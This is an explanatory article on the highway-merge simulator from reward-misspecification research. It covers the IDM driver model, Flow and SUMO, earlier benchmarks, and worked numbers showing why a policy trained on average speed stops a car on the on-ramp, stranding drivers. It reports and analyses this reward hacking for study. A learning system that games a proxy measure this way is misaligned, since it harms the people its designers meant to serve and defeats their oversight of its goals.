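# The highway-merge simulator in which rewarding average speed leads a controlled car to block the on-ramp

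## The simulated merge, its drivers and its two rewards

The highway merge is a small traffic simulation that researchers use to study reward hacking, in which a learning program scores well on the measure it trains on and badly on what its designers care about. Most cars travel along a highway, and the rest must merge into it from an on-ramp. A fixed formula that imitates human drivers controls nearly all the cars, and a neural network sets the acceleration of one or a few others. The designers want short journeys for everyone. They train the network on the cars' average speed, which seems like nearly the same goal, but larger networks learn to stop a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never has to slow for a merging car.

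Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced the test in this form in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. It was one of four simulations in their study, alongside a model of pandemic policy, an insulin controller for a diabetes patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Other groups have since used it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested ways to prevent the stop on the ramp, and Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, took their test problems from the 2022 set.

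### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step the agent receives some information about its situation, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns the information into an action. Here the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An episode, or rollout, is one run of the simulation from a starting situation to a time limit. Training searches for parameters that produce as much reward as possible over an episode.

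Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. Laidlaw and colleagues score a policy by its discounted return. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{average of}\,\left(r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right)$$

where the average runs over the chance events in the simulation and in the policy's own choices. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average of the reward per step. For the traffic task they set γ to 0.99, which means that a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

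Both groups trained their traffic policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, which improves a policy by small steps in the direction that raises the expected reward. Each round starts with the current policy driving in the simulator, with some randomness in its accelerations, while the computer records every step. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward should follow from each situation. The algorithm then makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. PPO also limits how far a single update can shift the policy, because the recorded driving came from the old policy and carries little information about a very different one.

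On the traffic task, Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a network of four layers with 512 units each to imitate cars controlled by a model of human driving. They then trained it with PPO for 250 rounds of 40,000 samples each, ten million samples in total. Pan and colleagues deliberately varied the size of the network, always giving the policy and critic the same dimensions.

PPO uses only the reward number, not the designers' intentions, so the choice of reward matters a great deal. The designers train the agent on a proxy reward and hold back the true reward, which expresses what they want, to judge the result. A mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification, and reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces the subject to students with the story of King Midas, which illustrates both. Midas's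 wish was misspecified, and his food turned to gold because the wish was carried out to the letter.

Researchers define these notions in slightly different ways. For Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a proxy is misspecified in a given environment if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. This test is strict, since a proxy would fail it even if it delayed the average driver by only one second. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking only when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving that was already available. In the merge, the base policy is imitated human driving, so their test is whether training made traffic worse than human-like driving would. They also require that the proxy track the true reward under ordinary driving, since a reward unrelated to the goal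 is not a proxy for it.

### SUMO and Flow

The merge runs in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator. SUMO is microscopic, meaning it moves every vehicle individually instead of treating traffic as a fluid with a density and a flow rate. Other programs can read each car's state and change its speed while the simulation runs.

Flow uses that opening to turn a SUMO road into a reinforcement-learning task. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, wrote it to study what they call mixed autonomy, roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers. A user of Flow specifies the parts of a scenario separately: the road network, the cars on it, the rule that controls each car, the information each rule receives, and the measurements that go into the reward. At each time step, Flow reads positions and speeds from SUMO and passes the relevant ones to RLlib, a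 library of learning algorithms that holds the policy. The policy returns an acceleration, which Flow converts into a new speed for that step (a tenth of a second in one of Wu and colleagues' experiments). SUMO then moves all the cars, and Flow computes the reward.

Because the parts are separate, a researcher can replace the reward without changing the road, the drivers or the training procedure. Pan and colleagues relied on this, so if two of their agents behave differently under different rewards, the reward is the likely cause.

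### The formula behind the human-model cars

SUMO does not commit its users to one theory of driving. Version 1.1.0, which the experiments in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (2020) ran on, defaults to the Krauss model, under which a car goes as fast as it may while keeping enough distance to stop safely if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Pan and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) instead, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It gives a car's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, measured bumper to bumper, and the closing speed Δv, which is the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead:

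$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+\max\left(0,\; vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

The remaining symbols are constants that describe the driver. Wu and colleagues give these typical values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| T | time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead | 1 s |
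| a | strongest acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | how sharply acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 |
| s₀ | smallest gap, kept even in a jam | 2 m |

On an empty road only the first two terms in the bracket matter, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. The last term accounts for the car ahead by squaring the ratio of the driver's desired gap, s\*, to the actual gap, so it soon outweighs the other terms when the gap is too short. The desired gap grows with speed, and grows much more if the car is closing in on the one ahead. The maximum in the formula keeps the desired gap from falling below two metres when the car ahead pulls away.

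A highway car travelling at 20 m/s, 80 m behind another car at the same speed, has a closing speed of zero and a desired gap of 2 + 20 = 22 m. The speed term is (20/30)⁴, about 0.20, and the gap term is (22/80)², about 0.08, so the car accelerates at 1 − 0.20 − 0.08, or roughly 0.7 m/s². If a car from the on-ramp then merges 40 m ahead at 15 m/s, the closing speed becomes 5 m/s. This adds 100/2.45, or about 41 m, to the desired gap, bringing it to 63 m. The gap term rises to (63/40)², about 2.5, and the acceleration falls to 1 − 0.2 − 2.5, or −1.7 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the highway car has slowed to 19.83 m/s and the gap has shrunk by half a metre. The car behind it now has a slower leader and brakes too. One merge therefore slows several highway cars a little, and each loss of speed lowers an average-speed reward.

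At zero speed, the same formula reduces to a[1 − (s₀/s)²], which is positive whenever the gap is longer than two metres. So a stationary human-model car with open road ahead always pulls away, unless SUMO's right-of-way rules hold it back. One that comes up behind a stationary car stops about two metres short of it and stays there until that car moves. A single stationary car on the ramp holds up every car behind it.

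In *Cooperative Cruising*, a General Motors and Berkeley study of cars with adjustable cruise control, Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024) credit the IDM with reproducing traffic jams, stop-and-go waves and congestion at bottlenecks. But the IDM only covers how a driver follows the car in front. Other parts of SUMO determine when a driver changes lanes and what gap they accept. In Veksler and colleagues' simulation of a stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, drivers who pushed into small gaps lowered both the speed and the number of cars getting through, while timid ones left lanes underused. The team had no highway data to calibrate this behavior, so they adjusted the aggressiveness by eye until it looked realistic. In Pan and colleagues' simulator, such settings probably also affect how much a merge lowers average speed, and therefore how strong the incentive is to avoid merging.

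### The road and the controls

Pan and colleagues' 2022 study simulates a road network they label Traffic-Mer, a straight highway with one on-ramp. Far more cars travel on the highway than on the ramp. Cars that follow a model of human driving use both roads, and among them are controlled cars, which the papers call AVs (autonomous vehicles). A learned policy sets the controlled cars' acceleration. The layout is based on an earlier Flow benchmark in which controlled cars were supposed to smooth the highway traffic.

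For each controlled car, the policy receives six numbers: the position and speed of the car itself, of the car immediately ahead and of the car immediately behind. It doesn't receive the number of cars on the highway, their average speed or how long any car has been travelling, so the task is partially observed. The reward, however, also depends on cars far beyond these three. During training, the policy can therefore come to favour an action that raises the reward through its effect on traffic the policy never observes.

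The policy sets only the acceleration of each controlled car, a single continuous number, and does not steer. Braking is negative acceleration, so the policy can stop a car through its normal action. The simulator handles a car stopped on the ramp correctly, so any failure has to come from the reward. In the same study, some agents playing the game Riverraid instead exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, and collected reward for surviving.

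### The true reward and the proxy

Pan and colleagues state the true objective for their traffic tasks in words: minimise commute time and accelerations. When they explain their types of flawed reward they treat it as a weighted sum, in which the acceleration part stands for carbon emissions. Schematically,

$$R_{\text{true}} = -(\text{average commute time}) - w\cdot(\text{acceleration})$$

with a positive weight w for the importance of smooth driving. They publish no value for w in the paper, so a difference between two points on their reward plots has no direct translation into minutes lost.

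The proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed. The paper's summary of the tasks describes the change only as velocity replacing commute, which would leave the acceleration term unchanged. The paper classes the flaw as ontological, meaning that the proxy and true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept. Here the concept is congestion, which can be measured by how long trips take or how fast cars are moving.

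Laidlaw and colleagues use a simpler pair of rewards. Their proxy is the average speed of all cars, and their true reward is negative commute time, with no term for smooth driving. They define commute time as the total over all vehicles in the main text and as the average in the appendix. The two definitions differ only in scale, and so rank policies identically, as long as the same number of cars takes part under every policy. True-reward figures from the two papers are therefore on different scales and measure somewhat different things, even though the road is the same.

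The difference probably matters little for the blocking behaviour. A parked car does not accelerate, and highway cars that never meet a merging car have less reason to brake. The acceleration part of the 2022 objective would therefore hardly penalise a car that stops on the ramp, and might even reward it slightly. In both versions, the penalty for blocking has to come from the commute time.

Average speed is a realistic choice of reward. Wu and colleagues judged their controllers by the speed of the whole system, and Veksler and colleagues define traffic efficiency as average speed. For one car on a fixed route, raising the average speed always shortens the commute, because the time is the distance divided by the average speed. With many cars, a higher average speed no longer guarantees a shorter average commute. A stationary car can lower the average speed by no more than its own share,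 since its speed cannot fall below zero, but its commute gets longer for as long as it stands there.

Average speed can also mislead on roads that cars enter and leave during the simulation, a problem Veksler and colleagues take from earlier work by Cui and others. A controller can raise the average speed of the cars inside by keeping others from entering, because the average leaves out cars waiting at the edge. This would happen in the merge too if a queue on the ramp reached back to the point where new cars appear. Veksler and colleagues therefore start each car's clock at its planned entry time. If a car waits 60 seconds to enter and then covers 500 m in 20 seconds, the usual measure gives 25 m/s, while theirs gives 500 m over 80 seconds, or 6.25 m/s. They then calculate each car's percentage change from its own speed in a simulation with only human-model drivers, and average those changes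 over all cars.

This penalizes blocking traffic more heavily but does not rule it out as a strategy, contrary to what Veksler and colleagues write, because no car can lose more than 100% of its speed. If a policy stranded one car in ten for good, the average change would still be positive as long as the other nine each gained a little over 11%. Whether they could gain that much on a given road depends on how much the merging cars were slowing them down.

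## The earlier benchmark: controlled cars that smooth highway traffic

The merge began as a task about easing traffic jams. *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of standard problems in Flow so that research groups could compare learning methods on the same roads. Robotics and game-playing researchers already had shared tests, but each traffic research group had to spend time rebuilding its own scenarios. The set has four layouts: a figure eight that crosses itself, a highway merge, a grid of city streets and a bottleneck where the lanes narrow in stages. Variations in size and in the number of controlled cars bring the total to 11 tasks, according to the Robohub article *Autonomous vehicles for social good*. A single computer controls some of the cars, or the traffic lights, and the other cars are simulated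 to drive like people.

### Damping the waves behind a merge

The braking caused by a merging car can grow as it spreads back along a busy highway. Each driver may brake a little harder than the one in front, so that a small slowdown at the ramp becomes a patch of stopped cars upstream. Traffic researchers call this a stop-and-go wave. *Traffic expertise meets residual RL* (2024), which reuses the Flow merge, treats entering cars as disturbances that set off such waves upstream of the merge point.

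A controlled car on the highway can help by slowing early and gently as it nears the ramp. This opens a gap for the merging car and lets the cars behind slow gently too, so nobody has to brake hard.

Vinitsky and colleagues set up three versions of the merge, with controlled cars making up 10%, 25% or 33% of the traffic. In *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) based their own small merge on the 10% version. Their highway runs for 600 m before the merge and 100 m after it, and the ramp is 200 m long. Each hour, 2,000 cars try to enter on the highway and 200 on the ramp. One in ten highway cars and none of the ramp cars are controlled, so there is about one controlled car for every car that merges.

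One network controls up to five cars at once, adding them in the order they enter. For each car, it receives the car's speed, the speeds of the cars ahead and behind, and the gaps to both.

The training reward in the benchmark measures how close all the cars come to a desired speed, and subtracts a penalty when a controlled car follows too closely. As Cui and colleagues write it,

$$r_t=\frac{\max\left(\lVert V_d\mathbf{1}\rVert-\lVert V_d\mathbf{1}-v\rVert,\;0\right)}{\lVert V_d\mathbf{1}\rVert}-\alpha\sum_{i}\max\left(h_{\max}-h_i,\;0\right)$$

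Here V_d is the desired speed, v is the list of the speeds of all n cars on the road, **1** is a list of n ones, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The sum on the right runs over the controlled cars. Car i is penalized when h_i, its gap to the car ahead, falls below h_max, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The first part of the formula equals one minus the typical (root-mean-square) shortfall from the desired speed, as a fraction of that speed, with a floor at zero. It equals 1 when every car drives at V_d.

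*Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) trains controllers on overhead images of the same kind of merge. It explains that the gap penalty guards against bunching, which can start new waves. It sets h_max to one, with the gap measured in time.

The score for the merge, as opposed to the training reward, is plain average speed. The 2018 team's poster, *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, gives the results in metres per second, averaged over 40 runs:

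| Share of controlled cars | Human-model cars only | ARS | ES | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 11.1 | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| 33% | 7.4 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 14.1 | 14.5 |

ARS (augmented random search) and ES (evolution strategies) change the network's parameters at random and move them toward the changes that scored well. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is closely related to PPO. Every method beat human-model traffic by a wide margin, and the best roughly doubled its speed with only 10% of the cars controlled. Controlling more cars did not reliably help. TRPO did better with 10% than with 25% or 33%, and the best score was the same at 25% and 33%. One likely reason is that the network has to choose more accelerations at once, which makes the search harder.

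### Which cars the 2022 version controls

Pan and colleagues kept the general shape of the road but changed which cars the policy drives. In the benchmark, the controlled cars are on the highway, so the policy can make merging easier or harder for the ramp cars but doesn't control them. Villarreal and colleagues added a second ramp and still placed controlled cars only on the highway. In Pan and colleagues' 2022 version, the controlled car comes up the on-ramp, so the policy decides whether it merges at all.

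The other change is to the reward. The 2022 proxy uses average speed where the benchmark used closeness to a desired speed, and the two treat a stationary car very differently. Take 25 cars and a desired speed of 20 m/s, and leave out the gap penalty:

| Situation | Average speed, as a share of 20 m/s | Benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 cars at 16 m/s | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 24 cars at 20 m/s, one stopped | 0.96 | 0.80 |
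| 22 cars at 20 m/s, three stopped | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Because the benchmark reward squares each car's shortfall, one stopped car lowers the reward as much as all 25 cars driving 4 m/s below the target speed. An agent trained on average speed would gain by stopping one car, or three, if that let the others go from 16 to 20 m/s. An agent trained on the benchmark reward would gain nothing from stopping one car and lose by stopping three. On a busier road, though, one stopped car is a smaller part of the total, so a large enough gain for the others could still outweigh the penalty. Rewarding average speed instead removed this penalty, which happened to discourage the behaviour that Pan and colleagues later found.

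### Why a merge suits the study of flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues looked for simulations that, like real problems, require balancing several goals at once. In a merge, highway drivers want to keep their speed, ramp drivers want to get on, and hard braking wastes fuel and is unpleasant for passengers. A reward can fail by weighing one of these wrongly or leaving it out, which can't happen when the only goal is to win a board game.

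They also point out that designers in practice settle for a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than the thing they care about. Speed is easier than commute time in both respects. A roadside sensor can measure speed as a car passes, while measuring a commute time requires following the same car for its whole trip. Speed also gives the learning algorithm a number at every step, while a commute time is final only when the trip ends.

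On a real road, the missing commute times would hide the fault. The simulator tracks every car from entry to exit, so it can compute both rewards for the same run, and researchers can train on one and plot the other. A policy that strands simulated drivers for an entire episode uses only some computer time, so researchers can deliberately train many bad policies to see when the trouble begins.

Pan and colleagues chose the flawed reward, but average speed is a reasonable objective in this field, which makes their result harder to dismiss. Vinitsky and colleagues ranked their merge controllers by average speed, and Villarreal and colleagues claim that their image-based controllers improve it by up to 8% on the merge. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the average speed of all vehicles as the training reward on a figure-eight road.

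The 2018 team had other measures available. In their poster, they scored the street grid by average delay and the bottleneck by outflow, the number of cars that get through per hour. Delay is close to what Pan and colleagues call the true reward, and if the merge had used it, a car stopped on the ramp would have affected the score. Vinitsky and colleagues also planned to study fairness, asking whether learning could find what is best for everyone without unfairly penalizing some, as happens to the driver stuck on the ramp in the 2022 merge.

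### Average speed on a road that cars enter and leave

Cui and colleagues object that on open roads, which cars join and leave during a run, a policy can raise average speed by keeping cars out. A controlled car can do this by slowing down just after entering, which holds back the cars behind it and gives the few already inside room to speed up. This is impossible on a closed loop such as the figure eight, where the same cars are present throughout.

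To see whether an agent would do this, they trained the same kind of network on three rewards and compared the results with traffic made up only of human-model cars:

| Training reward | Cars leaving per hour | Cars entering per hour | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human-model cars) | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.3 |
| Original benchmark reward | 1,725 | 1,769 | 19.0 |
| Average speed | 1,379 | 1,408 | 19.3 |
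| Outflow | 1,804 | 1,865 | 16.2 |

The agent trained on average speed reached the highest average speed, but 11% fewer cars got through than with no control. The difference is far too large to be chance over 100 test runs. The original benchmark reward raised both speed and outflow, which suggests that the gains in the 2018 results did not come only from keeping cars out.

On a longer road, average speed was misleading even though the agent wasn't trained to maximize it. Cui and colleagues simulated a single-lane version of Interstate 696 in Michigan, with about 3 km of highway before the merge and 5 km after. They trained a network from scratch to control up to 30 cars, with outflow as its reward. It learned badly, and only 367 cars an hour left the road, against 937 for traffic that followed a human-driver model. Yet its average speed was 19.6 m/s, the highest of any method they tried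 on that road, so ranking the methods by speed would have put one of the worst first.

In another of their experiments, each controlled car had its own copy of a shared policy and received reward only while it was on the road. When the reward was the average speed of all traffic, with no bonus for finishing the trip, a controlled car on the highway stopped and let the merging cars pass at full speed. This is nearly the reverse of the 2022 result, in which a ramp car stops and the highway cars benefit. But it was not a successful exploit, because the policy did badly on the quantity it was rewarded for. Average speed fell to 1.5 m/s, and outflow fell to 271 cars an hour, about 17% of the human-model figure. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the agent collecting more reward the longer it stays, which can trap training in a poor solution early on. Adding a bonus of 20 for leaving the road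 raised outflow to 1,745. Also penalizing each controlled car for every moment on the road, and cutting the weight on average speed to a fifth, raised it to 1,797.

Cui and colleagues propose judging open roads by outflow, since a policy that keeps cars out must eventually let fewer cars through. This would penalize holding cars back at the entrance, but not necessarily blocking a ramp. In their merge, the ramp supplies only 200 of the 2,200 cars an hour, and total outflow with human-model traffic was only 1,558. If closing the ramp let the highway's own 2,000 cars an hour run freely, outflow would rise. Their controlled cars never use the ramp, so they could not park there. They do mention an objective that would penalize a blocked ramp, which is to minimize the longest delay of any single vehicle, but they chose to concentrate on outflow.

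Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise a separate problem with the earlier work in *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*. Researchers had generally tested these driving policies under the same limited conditions used in training, but traffic on real roads varies widely. A policy that achieves high speed or outflow on one simulated merge may therefore not do as well on a busier or quieter one.

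### What a recent merging study rewards and measures

Later work on merging uses richer rewards. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) controls cars on both the highway and the ramp, and these cars can change lanes, adjust their gaps and set their acceleration. A roadside unit sends each car a summary of the traffic before the merge, in the merging area and on the ramp, which is far more information than the six numbers the 2022 policy receives for each controlled car. Traffic is heavy, with 3,600 cars an hour per lane on the highway and 900 on the ramp. In the main set-up, 60% of all cars are controlled.

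Their reward has six parts, which cover speed, safety, comfort, queues, lane changes and deadlock. A squashing function keeps each part between −1 and 1 before the weights apply, so that no single part takes over. The deadlock part is aimed at a stuck merging car. For a car at position x on an acceleration lane of length L, the penalty is

$$-\exp\left(-\frac{(x-L)^2}{10L}\right)$$

On a 100 m lane, this penalty is −1 at the end, about −0.08 halfway along and almost zero at the start. It discourages a car from running out of lane, but a car that stopped on the ramp before reaching the lane would not incur it. The queue penalty would not directly affect that car either, since it applies to queues in the acceleration lane and on the highway before the merge. The speed part would still lower the car's score, because it includes each controlled car's own speed as well as the average for the road,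 and a stopped car gets the lowest possible score for its own speed.

The measurements guard against blocking better than the reward does. Ibork and colleagues still define efficiency as the average speed of all vehicles on the highway segment, which a blocking policy could raise. They also report collisions, comfort, queue length (cars in a row moving at under 2 m/s) and a success rate, the share of ramp cars that merge without crashing or stopping. They do not say that the queue figure is for the ramp alone, so a shorter queue on the highway could partly hide a longer one on the ramp. But the success rate would fall to zero if a policy held back every ramp car, however fast the highway traffic moved.

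Z-Merge's own comparison with a rival method shows that similar average speeds can hide a large difference in merging success. With 60% of cars controlled, Z-Merge averages 23.3 m/s, 4% faster than the 22.4 m/s of the rival, which sees only nearby traffic. But 93% of ramp cars merge successfully under Z-Merge and 83% under the rival, so about two and a half times as many fail to merge under the rival.

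## Rewarding average speed: the car that stops on the ramp

Pan and colleagues trained policies of many sizes to maximise the average speed of all the cars, then compared how they drove. With a small policy, the controlled car merges onto the highway, and the cars behind it slow down slightly to make room. With a larger policy, the controlled car stops on the ramp and stays there.

The human-model cars behind it have to stop too. Since nobody is merging any more, the highway drivers have no reason to brake near the junction, and they speed up. They greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, so the average speed rises even though the few stopped cars count as zeros. The average commute gets longer because the people on the ramp never arrive. Pan and colleagues call this increase significant but don't give it in minutes.

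Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the result and did give figures. Their true reward is negative commute time, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed | −57.4 |
| Imitated human driving | −2.3 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 |

Training on average speed made the commute score 25 times worse than imitated human driving. The figures for the two trained policies are medians over five training runs. The average-speed policy seems to have blocked the ramp in all five, because the standard deviation between those runs was only 3.5, and it would have been above 20 if even one had kept merging about as well as the human imitation. A policy trained on commute time (last row) cut the penalty by about 60% compared with imitated human driving, so the agent could have improved traffic on this road without stranding anyone.

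Laidlaw and colleagues began training from a network that already drove like the human model, and therefore merged, so the stopping came from training on average speed rather than from a random start. But they also tuned the training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur, because they needed it to test ways of preventing it. Their five runs therefore show that the exploit appears reliably under settings that favour it. They are weaker evidence of how often it would appear for an engineer who rewarded average speed without trying to produce reward hacking.

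### Why a stopped car raises the average

The average-speed reward at time step t is

$$\bar v_t=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}v_{i,t}$$

where n_t is the number of cars on the simulated roads at that moment and v_{i,t} is the speed of car i. A stopped car adds nothing to the sum but still counts in n_t.

Suppose that the average speed is v_m when the ramp cars merge. If the controlled car blocks the ramp instead, there are k stopped cars on the ramp and H cars on the highway, all travelling at a higher speed v_b. The average is then H·v_b/(H + k), and blocking gives the higher reward when

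$$\frac{v_b}{v_m}>1+\frac{k}{H}$$

With one stopped car for every 20 on the highway, the highway cars must speed up by more than 5% for blocking the ramp to raise the average speed, and with one for every four, they must speed up by more than 25%. This is why it matters so much that highway cars outnumber ramp cars. The condition doesn't depend on how long the stopped cars have been waiting, so a car that has stood still for an hour lowers the average as much as one that stopped a second ago.

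The rules at the junction may increase how much merging slows traffic. In the Flow merge that Cui and colleagues used, the two roads have equal priority, and if two cars reach the junction together, the slower one yields. A ramp car that arrives quickly can therefore force a highway car to give way. If Pan and colleagues kept this rule, which their paper does not discuss, a ramp car could reduce braking on the highway by arriving slowly. Slowing slightly on the ramp would then raise the reward a little, and training could move gradually from there to a complete stop. This is a guess about how the policy gets there, but it fits PPO's small updates.

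Once the car has stopped, little changes in the policy's inputs that could lead it to move the car again. While the car stands at the front of the queue, its position and speed stay the same, as do those of the car behind it, so only the two of the six inputs that describe the car ahead can vary. A human driver would probably get impatient after a few minutes and push into a gap, but the network that Laidlaw and colleagues used for traffic has no memory, so it responds to the same inputs in the same way however long the car has waited.

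Under ordinary driving, the two rewards mostly agree. Laidlaw and colleagues measured both when the cars imitated human drivers, and found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. This is expected if congestion is the main thing that varies, because it both lowers speeds and lengthens journeys. They point out that human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so human driving data would contain almost no cases where the rewards disagree. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation under policies trained on the proxy, with 30 runs for each policy. The merge with the average-speed reward was the only task they tested in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated. An engineer who compared the two rewards in recorded human driving would therefore conclude that average speed was a good substitute for commute time, but this would stop being true once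 the agent changed how the cars drove.

### Closed loops and open roads

Average speed is a safer reward on some roads than on others. Wu and colleagues built Flow to handle both closed and open networks.

On a closed loop, the same n cars drive for the whole run. Over T seconds they spend nT car-seconds on the road and cover a total distance of n·v̄·T, where v̄ is the average speed over the run. The time they take per metre is therefore

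$$\frac{nT}{n\,\bar v\,T}=\frac{1}{\bar v}$$

If the average speed rises from 10 to 12.5 m/s, the cars' combined travel time divided by their combined distance falls from 100 to 80 seconds per kilometre. This holds however the cars behave, because every car stays in the average. Parking a car on a single-lane ring also gains nothing, since every other car soon has to stop behind it.

Even on a closed network, a higher average speed guarantees only that the cars cover more distance in total, and some drivers can still be stuck. One of the networks in Flow consists of two circular tracks joined together, and Wu and colleagues note that it typically becomes congested where the tracks merge. A controlled car could park on one track and free up the other. The cars as a group would then cover more distance in the same time, while those behind the parked car covered none.

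Even that guarantee doesn't hold on an open road, because a policy can raise the average speed by keeping cars out. Cui and colleagues note that if cars enter at a constant rate, average speed, the number of cars leaving per hour and average delay all rank policies in the same order. In a simulation, the rate often varies because cars have to wait outside the network when there is no room to enter.

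Cui and colleagues asked for 2,200 cars an hour in their own merge, and each run lasted 1,000 seconds, so about 610 cars should have entered. With only human-model cars, about 480 entered, leaving roughly 130 waiting outside at the end of a run. With the policy trained on average speed, about 390 entered, leaving roughly 220 waiting. A car that stops on the ramp can keep traffic out in the same way once the queue behind it fills the ramp.

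### A worked example

This example uses invented round numbers. A highway car enters every 2 seconds and drives 1 km. If the ramp cars merge, the highway runs at 20 m/s, each highway car takes 50 seconds, and 25 of them are on the road at any time. If the controlled car blocks the ramp, the highway runs at 25 m/s, each highway car takes 40 seconds, and 20 of them are on the road at any time. A new car arrives at the ramp every 30 seconds, and the ramp has room for four. For simplicity, the highway changes speed as soon as the ramp closes, and the calculations ignore the time that ramp cars spend driving.

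The speeds of the highway cars add up to 500 m/s in both cases, with 25 cars at 20 m/s under merging and 20 cars at 25 m/s under blocking. The total is the same because one car enters every two seconds and each covers 1,000 m, so together the highway cars must cover 500 m every second, whatever their speed. The average speed is therefore always 500 m/s divided by the number of cars on the simulated roads, and a policy can raise it only by reducing that number.

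| Cars stopped on the ramp | Cars on the road in total | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ramp cars merge) | 25 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 21 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 22 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 23 | 21.7 |
| 4 (ramp full) | 24 | 20.8 |
| 5 (if there were room) | 25 | 20.0 |

Blocking takes five cars off the highway and adds at most four to the ramp. Once the ramp is full, the average stays at 20.8 m/s for as long as the block lasts, above the 20 m/s that merging gives. If the ramp had room for one more car, blocking would only match merging's average, and with room for two more it would give a lower one. A longer ramp therefore makes blocking less rewarding, even though it lets more people get stuck inside the network.

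Now add up everyone's time, including the time of the cars waiting outside. With five fewer cars on the highway at any moment, the highway drivers save five car-seconds every second. After t seconds the queue contains t/30 cars, so it costs t/30 car-seconds every second:

$$\text{total saved}=5t,\qquad \text{total lost}=\frac{t^2}{60}$$

After 150 seconds the queue has five cars, and from then on the queued cars lose more time each second than the highway cars save. After 300 seconds both totals are 1,500 car-seconds, and ten cars are waiting, four on the ramp and six outside. After 600 seconds the highway cars have saved 3,000 car-seconds and the queued cars have lost 6,000. The average-speed reward for blocking the ramp never falls below the reward for merging, so an agent trained on it has no incentive to reopen the ramp.

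The exploit doesn't seem to need carefully chosen numbers, even though the margin between 20.8 and 20 m/s is narrow. In the merge that Cui and colleagues simulated, human-model traffic is so congested that it averages only 7.3 m/s. Suppose that closing the 200 m ramp let the highway's 2,000 cars an hour run freely at 20 m/s. About 19 of them would then be on the 700 m road at any time. The ramp would hold about 28 stopped cars, each taking up 7 m (a 5 m car and a 2 m gap). With the ramp full, the average speed of all the cars would be about 8 m/s, slightly better than with no control. The queue would take more than eight minutes to get that long, and for most of that time the average would be much higher. This is a rough estimate, and nobody in that study controlled a ramp car, but it suggests that blocking the ramp can raise average speed on a crowded road even when the ramp is long.

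### How commute time counts trips that never finish

Whether blocking counts as a failure depends on how the true reward handles the people who are still waiting. "Average commute time" sounds like a single quantity, but there are several reasonable ways to compute it when some trips are unfinished. Applied to the invented road 600 seconds after the ramp closes, they disagree:

| How commute time is measured | Ramp cars merge | Ramp blocked |
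|---|---|---|
| Average length of finished trips | 50 s | 40 s |
| Total time spent by cars on the simulated roads | 15,000 car-seconds | 14,160 car-seconds |
| The same total, plus cars waiting outside | 15,000 car-seconds | 18,000 car-seconds |
| Average time since entering, for cars now on the roads | 25 s | 107 s |

Counting only finished trips makes blocking look like a 20% improvement, because nobody on the ramp ever finishes. The total time spent on the simulated roads also favours blocking, because it depends only on how many cars are on the roads, and the average speed on this example's road depends on the same number. A researcher who measured commutes that way would find no conflict between the proxy and the true reward, and would conclude that the agent had done well.

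Blocking looks bad only if the measure includes the cars outside or keeps a clock running for each car stuck on the ramp. Running clocks also reveal the problem sooner. After about 110 seconds, the average time since entering exceeds the 25-second average for merging. Once the ramp is full, it rises by another 17 seconds for every 100 seconds that pass, without limit.

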